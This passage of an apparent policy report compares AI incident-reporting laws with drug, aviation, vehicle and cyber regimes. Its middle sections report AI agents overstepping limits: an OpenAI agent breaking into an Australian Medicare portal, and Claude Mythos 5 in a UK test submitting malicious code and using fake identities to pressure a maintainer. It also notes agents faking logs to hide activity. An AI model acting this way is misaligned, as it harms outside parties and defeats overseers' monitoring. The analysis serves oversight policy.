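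This is a good argument against strict technical standards, but it does little to justify narrow reporting triggers, because lawmakers can't learn about demonstrated risks from incidents that nobody reports. Someone who wants few rules and plenty of evidence should arguably want more incident reports, especially on thefts and escapes that happened not to injure anyone.

A better defence of narrow triggers is that they keep the number of reports manageable. If companies had to report every chatbot mistake, Cal OES would receive more reports than it could handle and companies would spend a lot of time on paperwork. But a rule requiring companies to report stolen weights would produce very few reports, so this defence doesn't justify waiting until someone is injured.

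Wider definitions can also create years of uncertainty. In comments on a federal proposal that uses the phrase "critical safety incident", the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed. Companies can already apply California's definition, even if "materially increased catastrophic risk" will cause arguments.

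Howell (2026) makes a different complaint about scope in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, also for the American Enterprise Institute. She argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing those of frontier models, and that developers can't be expected to do it alone. The CV case supports her, since none of the three laws requires the recruitment company to report its biased rankings. Lowering the computing threshold wouldn't help, because the duty to report falls on whoever trained the model.

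### One national rule or several state ones

President Trump's December 2025 executive order argues that 50 different sets of state rules would hold back innovation and make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. Law firms disagree about how different the frontier laws are. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* treats the 72-hour deadline as part of another unique state standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonised and in effect a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

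For incident reports, the second view is more convincing. The triggers are the same, so a company has to decide only once whether an event qualifies. It can then send much the same page to four recipients in three states within 72 hours. Illinois' audits will cost far more than these reports. But the differences may grow if California widens its triggers or New York's new office writes its own rules.

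Few start-ups will have to report anything, because few train models with more than 10^26 operations. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* argues on behalf of start-ups that the laws still affect companies that build on these models. That is plausible if developers pass on their costs, but short incident reports would add very little to the price of a model. Engine also notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar earlier ones, and that OpenAI described the approach as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set the national standard. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that Illinois lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market.

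States could also share the incident reports they receive. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes doing this securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. The RAISE Act already allows New York's office to pass reports to other government bodies, and shared reports stay exempt from New York's public records law. Sharing would help the 47 states without a reporting law more than it would help companies, which would still have to file in each of the three states that have one.

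The federal government opposes state AI laws of this kind. Trump's order relies on lawsuits by the Justice Department and the threat of withholding federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House followed the order with a policy framework, calling for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard to override state rules. Hayden (2026) writes in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that the administration defends its position by citing the danger of "woke" state laws, such as the RAISE Act. Hayden adds that two earlier attempts to override state AI laws through legislation had failed.

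The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* says the order led Colorado, Utah and Texas to roll back or narrow legislation, but finds that it didn't stop the laws in California, New York and Illinois. By June, states were increasingly regulating AI despite the warning, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the California, New York and Illinois laws.

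An executive order can't repeal a state law. Only Congress or the courts can override SB 53, and as of early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law to do so. Companies therefore have to comply with state rules that the White House is campaigning against.

All three states let a developer meet its reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has designated as at least roughly as strict as its own. New York would still require a copy of every report, and Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits.

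## Two incidents of 2026 and who was told

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 left unusually detailed records of who knew what and when. In one, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Nobody was hurt, and the reporting laws described above probably didn't require anyone to report either incident.

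### The Medicare portal in Australia

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a site that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that it happened during internal training and evaluation, so no customer was involved.

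OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent had run commands on the server without an account or password. The agent had also read parts of the site's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, deleted data or kept access to the server.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's account in *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) broadly agrees. He said the agent had accessed public and non-public files, but described the portal's contents as non-sensitive statistics. His description is hard to reconcile with *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026), which describes the portal as containing private information.

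The table gives dates in Australian time. Some reports give 18 June because it was still that date in California when the agent got in. The Guardian's reporting, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), is the source for the entries on the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency) and on the first request for details.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
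|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the break-in |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and notify the Australian Signals Directorate |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity officials learn of it |
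| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public |

The public therefore learned of the break-in 97 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI didn't know about it. The company discovered the break-in only because it reviewed billions of old training and evaluation runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It then took at least 29 days to tell Australia.

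OpenAI says it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and admits that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The explanation isn't very convincing, because the email had only five paragraphs and OpenAI could presumably have written most of them in August. The account was also still incomplete after the wait. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered the company's statement in late September, and by early October OpenAI had reported a sixth government site.

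OpenAI added to the delay by writing to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, so nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. Services Australia was also slow, taking 12 days to ask for details even though OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in that first email.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), he said the models had accessed the sites "in ways they were not directed to". OpenAI's September statement had said "not authorised to", which is more candid because the main complaint is that Australia hadn't given permission. At the same hearing, Anthropic said a review of its records had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems.

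### The UK AI Security Institute's test

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert and then reviewed the records. In 10 of the runs, agents had taken 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

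In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer caught the code and rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

AISI accepts some of the blame. It set up some runs wrongly, which made the challenge appear unsolvable to the agent unless it went beyond the task. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI's general network security monitoring raised the alarm, but it wasn't designed to watch a test as it ran.

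Before publishing its report on 4 August, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) included a comment from Anthropic the same day, so the company knew by then at the latest.

AISI took a week from discovery to a public report, and OpenAI took at least six weeks from discovery to a public apology. The comparison is a little unfair, because AISI had 122 runs to review and OpenAI had billions. AISI was also reporting on another organization's model, which is less embarrassing than reporting on one's own.

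AISI and Anthropic published further investigations on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs and calls its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario for AISI to examine whether a developer could dismiss such behaviour because the model thought everything was simulated. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions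 a simulation.

### What the EU, California and New York would have required

In the EU, neither incident may require a report, because the AI Act exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market. For the Medicare agent, this depends on whether OpenAI had already released the same model in the EU. If it had, there is a decent argument that the break-in was a "serious cybersecurity breach" under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. The break-in succeeded, unlike the alleged attempt on RubyGems, but the agent apparently took no personal data and did no lasting damage, which weakens the argument.

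The UK case is easier. The attack failed, so it was a near miss and not reportable on its own.

In California, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm that didn't occur in either case. The fourth is deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the test for deception to the Hugging Face attack and found it uncertain whether the attack met each part, especially the requirement that the event show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

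The Medicare case looks weaker still, since an agent can break into a website without deceiving its developer. It would be stronger if the agent had hidden its actions from OpenAI. This is plausible, because METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had faked parts of their activity logs.

Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That attack involved around 700 agents, so Cal OES would presumably say the same about one agent on a statistics site. However, Snow spoke before METR published its findings in late August, and faked logs could be evidence of deception.

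While AISI was testing it, Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer and other outsiders. California's definition, however, covers only deception of the frontier developer, in this case Anthropic.

**New York's law** takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it covers neither incident. If the same events happened after that date, the result would be the same as in California, except that the deadline would be shorter.

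The next table shows when a report would have been due if the event had qualified. It counts from the latest date on which each company can have learned of its incident, 12 August for OpenAI and 4 August for Anthropic, so the real deadlines may have been earlier. An asterisk marks an answer that a missing fact could change.

| Case and law | Is the model covered? | Is the trigger met? | Report due if it were | Who would receive it | Would the affected country hear? |
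|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare, EU | Only if it was on the EU market* | Arguably | 17 August | AI Office | Only if the EU passed it on |
| Medicare, California | Only if training took over 10^26 operations* | Probably not, unless the agent hid its actions from OpenAI* | 27 August | Cal OES | No duty to tell Australia |
| Medicare, New York (as if in force) | Same as California* | Same as California* | 15 August | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No duty to tell Australia |
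| UK test, EU | Only if it was on the EU market* | No, the attack failed | 9 August | AI Office | The UK already knew |
| UK test, California | Only if training took over 10^26 operations* | No, the model deceived outsiders | 19 August | Cal OES | The UK already knew |
| UK test, New York (as if in force) | Same as California* | No, for the same reason | 7 August | Office in the Department of Financial Services | The UK already knew |

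The last column treats the UK as the affected country because AISI is part of its government. The maintainer may live in another country, whose government would have had to learn about the attack from public reports.

### Injury, testing and victims abroad

California's lawmakers left most events without injury out of the reporting requirement. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they amended the bill to limit certain kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm. Arnold and Llerena object that a government needs a report to find out how dangerous an event was, but under these laws the company has to settle much of that question before it knows whether to report.

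OpenAI now wants a wider law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise confidential information. The Medicare break-in closely fits this description. OpenAI made the proposal in August, the month its security team documented the break-in, but Australia heard nothing until September.

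In testing, the EU exempts work done before release, while California covers models in internal use but sets reporting triggers that an ordinary break-in doesn't meet. Large developers must also give California summaries of internal-use risk, a duty quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These may not fill the gap, because a company could easily write an honest summary that left out a break-in at a statistics site.

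None of these laws requires an outside tester to report. If AISI had said nothing, Anthropic might not have known there was anything to assess. A private evaluator with a commercial relationship to a developer might be slower to publish than AISI was.

A deadline also can't help with an event nobody has noticed. If OpenAI had told Australia within 72 hours of 12 August, the news would have arrived 26 days sooner, but still 57 days after the break-in. Only better monitoring could have shortened those 57 days by much. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar point in Scientific American about that summer's testing incidents. He said they had different causes, but "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored".

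Even a report filed on time might not have helped victims in another country. SB 53 lets Cal OES share incident reports within the US but doesn't mention foreign governments. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the EU share information with countries outside it under confidentiality agreements. Without such an agreement, a report to the AI Office on 17 August would have alerted EU officials, but not the Australian government, to a security hole in an Australian server.

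None of the three laws requires the developer to notify the organisation its model attacked, either. Services Australia needed that information more than any regulator did, because the vulnerability was still there in September and someone else could have exploited it.

### The case for keeping the triggers narrow

A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to force AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents. One good reason is the number of reports that testing could produce. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If an agent did something out of bounds in one run in a million, each billion runs would produce 1,000 events to report, most of them trivial.

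Wider triggers could also discourage useful tests. AISI found the behaviour because it gave capable models unusual freedom. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Scientific American that the experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", though he thought it needed better monitoring. If every bad action in a test led to a report and perhaps an investigation, developers would have a reason to run easier tests. AISI warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely they are elsewhere. An official who received only a short report might draw much stronger conclusions.

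Reporting to a regulator may not be the best use of the first few days after an incident. AISI dealt directly with GitHub and the people its agents had contacted, though no law required it to. Arnold and Llerena, who want more kinds of incidents to trigger reporting, accept that many events like the Hugging Face attack could be given longer deadlines so that staff can focus on limiting the damage.

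The argument about volume is persuasive for failed attempts and odd behaviour inside a test environment. It is much weaker for successful break-ins at outside organisations, which should be rarer and which somebody has to investigate anyway. Related events can also share a report. Most of AISI's 19 actions, for example, came from one sustained effort by one agent.

The stronger concern is that the consequences of finding an incident may discourage companies from looking. OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in because it chose to search its old records, and the discovery led to a parliamentary inquiry and weeks of bad publicity. A company that never looked would have had nothing to report and would have missed no deadline under laws that start the clock at discovery.

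## Reporting systems in medicine, transport and cybersecurity

Other industries have collected incident reports for decades and have deadlines similar to those in the AI laws. US drug companies get 15 days to report certain reactions, and 72 hours is a common limit for reporting cyberattacks. These older systems have run long enough to provide evidence of how much people actually report and what officials can learn from the reports.

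The table sets out four regimes, with an American and a European law for cybersecurity. NHTSA is the US road-safety regulator, and CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Protection for the reporter | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug safety | A serious reaction that the drug's label doesn't list | 15 days after the company hears of it | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A report is no admission that the drug caused the harm, and the names of patients and volunteers stay confidential | Looks for patterns, then may require new warnings or studies, or end the drug's approval |
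| Aviation Safety Reporting System (voluntary) | Anything that made flying less safe, including near misses | None, but 10 days to qualify for immunity | NASA | Confidentiality and limited immunity | Removes names, warns those who can fix the hazard and publishes the reports |
| Automated vehicles, US | A crash with the automation on in the last 30 seconds, above a certain severity | 5 days for severe crashes, the middle of the next month for others | NHTSA | Very little, as most of the report becomes public | Looks for defects and opens investigations, which can lead to recalls |
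| Cyber incidents, US (CIRCIA, not yet in force) | A substantial attack on critical infrastructure, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA | Exempt from public records requests, and regulators can't punish a company on the basis of its report alone | Warns likely targets and publishes anonymous trends |
| Cyber incidents, EU (NIS2) | An incident that has severely disrupted an important service, or could | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for details, a month more for a final report | National cyber response team or regulator | Reporting doesn't in itself increase liability | Replies within 24 hours where possible and alerts other affected countries |

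### The 15-day rule for drugs

A drug reaction counts as serious if, for example, it kills the patient, puts them in hospital, disables them or causes a birth defect. It is unexpected if the label doesn't mention it or mentions only a milder form. Companies report reactions that aren't both serious and unexpected every three months for the first three years after approval and yearly after that.

A drug company's report to the FDA needs only an identifiable patient, a person who reported the event, a suspected drug and the event itself. The company doesn't have to believe that its drug caused the event. The FDA therefore receives many reports of events that the drug didn't cause, but it doesn't have to wait for the company to determine the cause. Developers under the EU AI Act have a harder task, because they must judge within days whether a model directly or indirectly led to the harm.

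Doctors and patients can also report to the FDA, through a programme called MedWatch, but US law doesn't require them to.

### The proportional reporting ratio

With so many coincidences in the database, the FDA needs a way to decide which reports deserve attention. A simple method is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares one drug's reports with everyone else's:

ratio = (share of the drug's reports that name the reaction) / (same share for all other drugs)

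Suppose a new drug has 1,000 reports, 30 of which mention liver failure. All other drugs together have 100,000 reports, 500 of which mention it. The shares are 3% and 0.5%, so the ratio is 6. If the new drug had the same share as the other drugs, about 5 of its 1,000 reports would mention liver failure.

Evans, Waller and Davis, who described the method in 2001, suggested flagging a combination with at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce. In this example it is about 119, so chance is a very poor explanation.

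But the drug isn't necessarily six times as dangerous as others, because the ratio doesn't account for how many people took it. If the 30 reports covered every case, the risk would be 3 in 1,000 for a drug with 10,000 users and 3 in a million for one with 10 million, and the ratio would be 6 either way. The true number of liver failure cases is also almost certainly higher than 30, but nobody knows how many went unreported.

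The ratio can also change while the harm stays the same. If a newspaper story prompts 30 more people to report old cases of liver failure, the drug has 60 such reports out of 1,030, and its ratio nearly doubles to 11.7. If instead 2,000 people report headaches, liver failure falls to 30 of 3,000 reports and the ratio drops to 2. The ratio may also be high because doctors prescribe the drug mostly to people whose livers were already failing.

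A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate. Staff read the individual cases, look for other explanations and compare users with similar patients in medical records.

Even a rough count of users makes incident reports much more useful. Bayer withdrew its cholesterol drug cerivastatin in 2001 after reports of fatal muscle breakdown. Staffa, Chang and Green (2002) divided the number of reported deaths by the number of US prescriptions and got 3.16 per million for cerivastatin. The next-highest rate for a drug of its type was 0.19. These rates include only reported deaths, but differences in reporting habits could hardly explain a gap that wide.

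### Most drug reactions go unreported

Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated what share of drug reactions never reached the authorities. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Even for specific, serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

If 94% of cases go unreported, the 30 reports of liver failure would represent 500 cases. At 82% they would represent about 170, and at 98%, 1,500. Officials therefore have no standard factor by which to multiply reports to get the true number of cases. Alatawi and Hansen (2017) later found that the share of cases reported to the FDA's own database varied enormously between drugs and between reactions.

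People underreport some reactions more than others, which distorts the proportional reporting ratio. If they underreported all reactions equally, the two shares it compares would stay the same. Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2009) reviewed studies of why health professionals fail to report reactions. Many thought only severe reactions were worth reporting, and many feared looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion. Requesting suspicions in plain words on the reporting form may help with both.

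A reporting system can capture most incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites an estimate that US aviation's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. These collisions are easier to notice than side effects, which surely helps. It also helps that several groups can report the same collision. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% filed by others.

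### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began running the programme. NASA's analysts read the reports and may call the reporter with questions before removing the name and other identifying details. They send urgent hazards to whoever can fix them, such as the FAA or an aircraft maker.

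A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within 10 days of committing or discovering it can avoid a fine or suspension, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had no other in the past five years. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record. Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA passes them on with the names attached.

NASA has received more than two million reports, but that figure alone doesn't show what the promises achieved. Denmark has better evidence. Its air traffic controllers used to risk punishment for reporting their own errors, and filed about 15 reports a year. A 2001 law made reports confidential, freed controllers from penalties for most of what they reported, and made it an offence not to report. In the first year they filed about 980 reports, according to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who worked for the country's air traffic control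 company.

Controllers had clearly been leaving many incidents unreported, since flying didn't become 65 times more dangerous that year. Denmark changed several things at once, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise in reports came from immunity and how much from the new duty to report.

Immunity also affects which events people report. A pilot gains most from reporting a mistake that the FAA will probably discover anyway, such as flying at the wrong altitude while a controller is watching. NASA's archive is therefore a poor guide to how common each mistake is, although it's very good for finding out how mistakes happen.

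### Vehicle crash counts that can't be compared

NHTSA's order on automated vehicles is probably the existing rule most similar to the AI laws, because it requires companies to report on software that they keep updating. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged for now and said it plans to make it a permanent regulation.

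Under the order, the reporting period starts when a company receives an allegation from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint, whether or not it has checked the facts. This avoids a weakness of the AI laws, under which a company can argue about when it discovered an incident.

NHTSA's crash reporting system is much less useful for comparing companies, partly because its thresholds depend on the type of automation. An "automated driving system" does all the driving in at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi. "Level 2" systems steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road. If a robotaxi hits a pole and needs a tow truck, but nobody goes to hospital and no airbag inflates, the company must report the crash within five days. A carmaker doesn't have to report the same crash at all if the car was using a Level 2 system. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on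 Crash Reporting* also says that companies have sometimes put their systems in the wrong category.

Companies with the same type of system are also hard to compare. Some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars within moments, while others may not learn of a crash unless the owner tells them, so the company with better monitoring looks worse. Companies don't have to report how far their vehicles drove, either. If one had 200 crashes in 100 million miles and another had 20 in 2 million, NHTSA's website would show ten times as many crashes for the first, although its crash rate was a fifth of the other's.

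NHTSA has declined to collect mileage, saying the order is meant to give early warning of defects and isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparison. That is a fair defence, since one well-described crash can be enough to start an investigation. NHTSA also refused to require reports of near misses, because of the burden on companies.

Crash reporting is a fairly small burden at present. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports a year from 110 companies and estimates that each takes two hours, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's time. These figures are probably a good starting point for judging claims that incident reports would cripple AI developers, though an AI incident may well take longer to reconstruct than a crash.

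Companies may still leave things out of their reports. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA didn't mention the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticizes the 2025 version of the program for doing little about under-reporting. NHTSA rejected proposals for independent verification, saying it would delay the reports. NHTSA instead checks company reports against police reports, news stories and complaints, which works because a car crash usually leaves traces outside the company.

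### Cyberattacks and who has to report them

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022, but companies don't have to meet its reporting deadlines until CISA finishes the rule that defines them. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025. In the summer, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (Nextgov, 2026) reported a new target of September, which CISA also missed. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November.

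Much of the difficulty is that the CIRCIA rule overlaps with reports companies already owe to other agencies. Many companies asked for a narrower rule that fits those existing requirements. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into this, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else.

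NIS2, an EU directive that member states had to put into national law by October 2024, sets a much lower threshold for reporting than California's AI law. An incident can qualify if it could have caused severe disruption, even if it didn't. The directive covers cloud companies, so some hosts of foundation models already have to report under it. The EU's detailed rules for those companies also make the theft of their own trade secrets reportable. A developer that runs its own cloud would therefore probably have to report stolen model weights, even if nobody was hurt.

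Both cyber laws require the organisation that was attacked to report it. That makes sense when the attacker is a criminal, who is unlikely to report the attack, but when the attacker is a developer's own agent, the developer may be the only one who knows about it. For example, Services Australia couldn't have reported the break-in to its Medicare portal before OpenAI's email arrived, no matter how short the reporting deadline was.

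### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Officials can compare reports about a drug from different years because the drug stays the same, but a foundation model may change several times in a year. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update to GPT-4o within a week, so a report filed on day 15 would have described a version that was no longer available. The report could still have helped other developers avoid the same mistake, but officials would rarely collect enough reports on one version to calculate a useful ratio.

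Medical devices are a better example here. McKernon and colleagues describe a US database that gives each device a unique identifier and records its model and version. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a draft report form that asks for the AI model's version, release date, and intended and actual uses, as well as the tools and other systems involved.

The question about use matters because one model may write code, give medical advice and keep lonely people company, whereas most drugs have only a few uses. This variety can make a reporting ratio misleading. If 40 of 800 reports on a new model mention deleted files (5%), compared with 300 of 30,000 reports on all other models (1%), the ratio is 5. But most people use the new model as a coding agent with access to their files. Of the reports on other models, 5,000 concern coding agents, and 250 of those (5%) mention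 deleted files. Among coding agents, then, the ratio is about 1, which does not suggest a problem specific to the new model.

A doctor who suspects that a drug is causing harm can lower the dose and see if the patient improves. Chatbot use has no equivalent of a dose, since ten minutes could be spent on a recipe or on a conversation about suicide. Some harms also depend on months of use, and the user may have been ill or lonely before they began, which makes the cause harder to identify. No doctor oversees the use of the chatbot, as one would with a prescribed drug, to notice a change in the user and report it.

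The 15-day rule's limit to "unexpected" reactions would also transfer badly to AI. A reaction is unexpected if it isn't on the drug's label, which the FDA has to approve. AI developers write their own descriptions of a model's known faults, so if a law exempted known faults from fast reporting, a developer could publish a long, vague list and report almost nothing.

A foundation model's output is easier to reproduce than a drug reaction. Doctors can sometimes confirm that a drug caused a reaction by giving it to the patient again, but this is often too dangerous. Engineers who have the logs can run the same prompt on the same version of a model a thousand times without hurting anyone. They can establish, for example, that a chatbot recommends a fatal dose one time in 200, but rerunning the prompt can't establish whether a user would have become delusional without the chatbot.

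*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds no agreement on how to analyse AI incident data or compare it over time.

### What the proposals for AI borrow and change

Stanford HAI's policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) proposes a system that takes its basic design from drug safety reporting. Developers and users would report failures, misuse and unexpected behaviour after a model's release, and government would use the reports to find risks that tests had missed. The brief notes that social media companies had no duty to monitor or report harms, and that policymakers noticed problems such as mental health harm only once they had become crises. It argues that a system could start small and grow, without a new agency or a huge budget.

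Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, the team behind the brief plus one co-author, set out the design in more detail in a longer paper, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They would at first require reports only of narrowly defined, very severe events and leave everything else voluntary. They worry that a broad or vague duty would flood the system with poor reports or discourage people from reporting. They also think existing laws may already be enough to deal with many AI harms, since agencies such as the FDA and NHTSA can recall unsafe products, but that officials don't know where the harms are occurring.

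Starting with a narrow scope is sensible for an office with few staff. But drug companies must report mild and known reactions too, though less urgently, so the AI version would be weaker than the system it copies. The evidence on drugs suggests that the voluntary part would miss most events. It could still reveal new kinds of harm, as voluntary reports on drugs do, but it could not be relied on to show how common they are.

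How lawmakers define "severe" also matters. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), one advantage of adverse event reporting is that regulators don't need to specify the harms in advance. SB 53, which California enacted three months later, loses much of that advantage by listing four kinds of incident. The California report also suggests asking for more documentation as severity rises, so that minor events take little work to report.

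Wei and Heim looked at reporting systems in nine US industries, including nuclear power, rail and pesticides. Their main lesson concerns the purpose of these systems, which can be learning (finding out what went wrong so that others can avoid it) or accountability (making those responsible pay or change). Few systems manage both, because people report less when they expect to be fined for what they report. Wei and Heim therefore suggest separate systems, such as a voluntary one for learning, modelled on aviation's, and one for accountability, in which citizens' complaints can lead to an audit.

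Wei and Heim would take reports from more kinds of people than a typical drug or vehicle regime does. Aviation has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. Information about pesticides comes from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and most state governments, because harm can occur anywhere from the field to the dinner table. Wei and Heim think AI may need a similar range of sources. Their reports would cover near misses and violations of people's rights, such as discrimination, but not security incidents, in which outsiders compromise the AI system itself.

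If incidents can be reported through several channels, the same event will be reported more than once. In 2025, NHTSA reduced this duplication by no longer requiring more than one company to report a crash unless the companies had different information. It also gives reports of the same crash a shared number where it can match them, and reporting systems for AI incidents could do this from the start. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a federated system to avoid the fragmented and inconsistent reporting that healthcare ended up with because it lacked a common framework.

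Aviation's immunity for people who report incidents will be difficult to copy for AI. It works because the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots value its promise not to. AI engineers have no such licence and mainly fear their employer, especially after OpenAI's dismissals. A regulator's leniency would not protect them from being dismissed. NASA's practice of removing names before anyone else sees a report would help them more, but an employer may still be able to identify the reporter if only a few people knew about the incident. A government could instead offer immunity to the company, which might produce more reports but would be hard to justify if the company had ignored clear warnings.

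*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that AI agents could file reports themselves, a feature that none of the older systems have. An agent may detect damage in another company's system that neither the agent's developer nor its deployer can observe. The proposal includes filters for useless reports, since software could easily produce millions of them. An agent's report would be useful as a tip, but officials couldn't treat the absence of a report as evidence that nothing had happened, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face altered some of their own transcripts.

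## What governments need in order to act on reports

When the FDA receives a worrying report about a drug, it can demand more data from the company, have specialists judge the danger and require a new warning on the label. No authority described so far can do all of this for foundation models. To do so, an authority would need legal power to demand information, one secure place to receive it, a common form for reports, staff who can judge them, rules on confidentiality, power to require a correction, and a duty to warn others who face the same danger.

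### Getting a usable report

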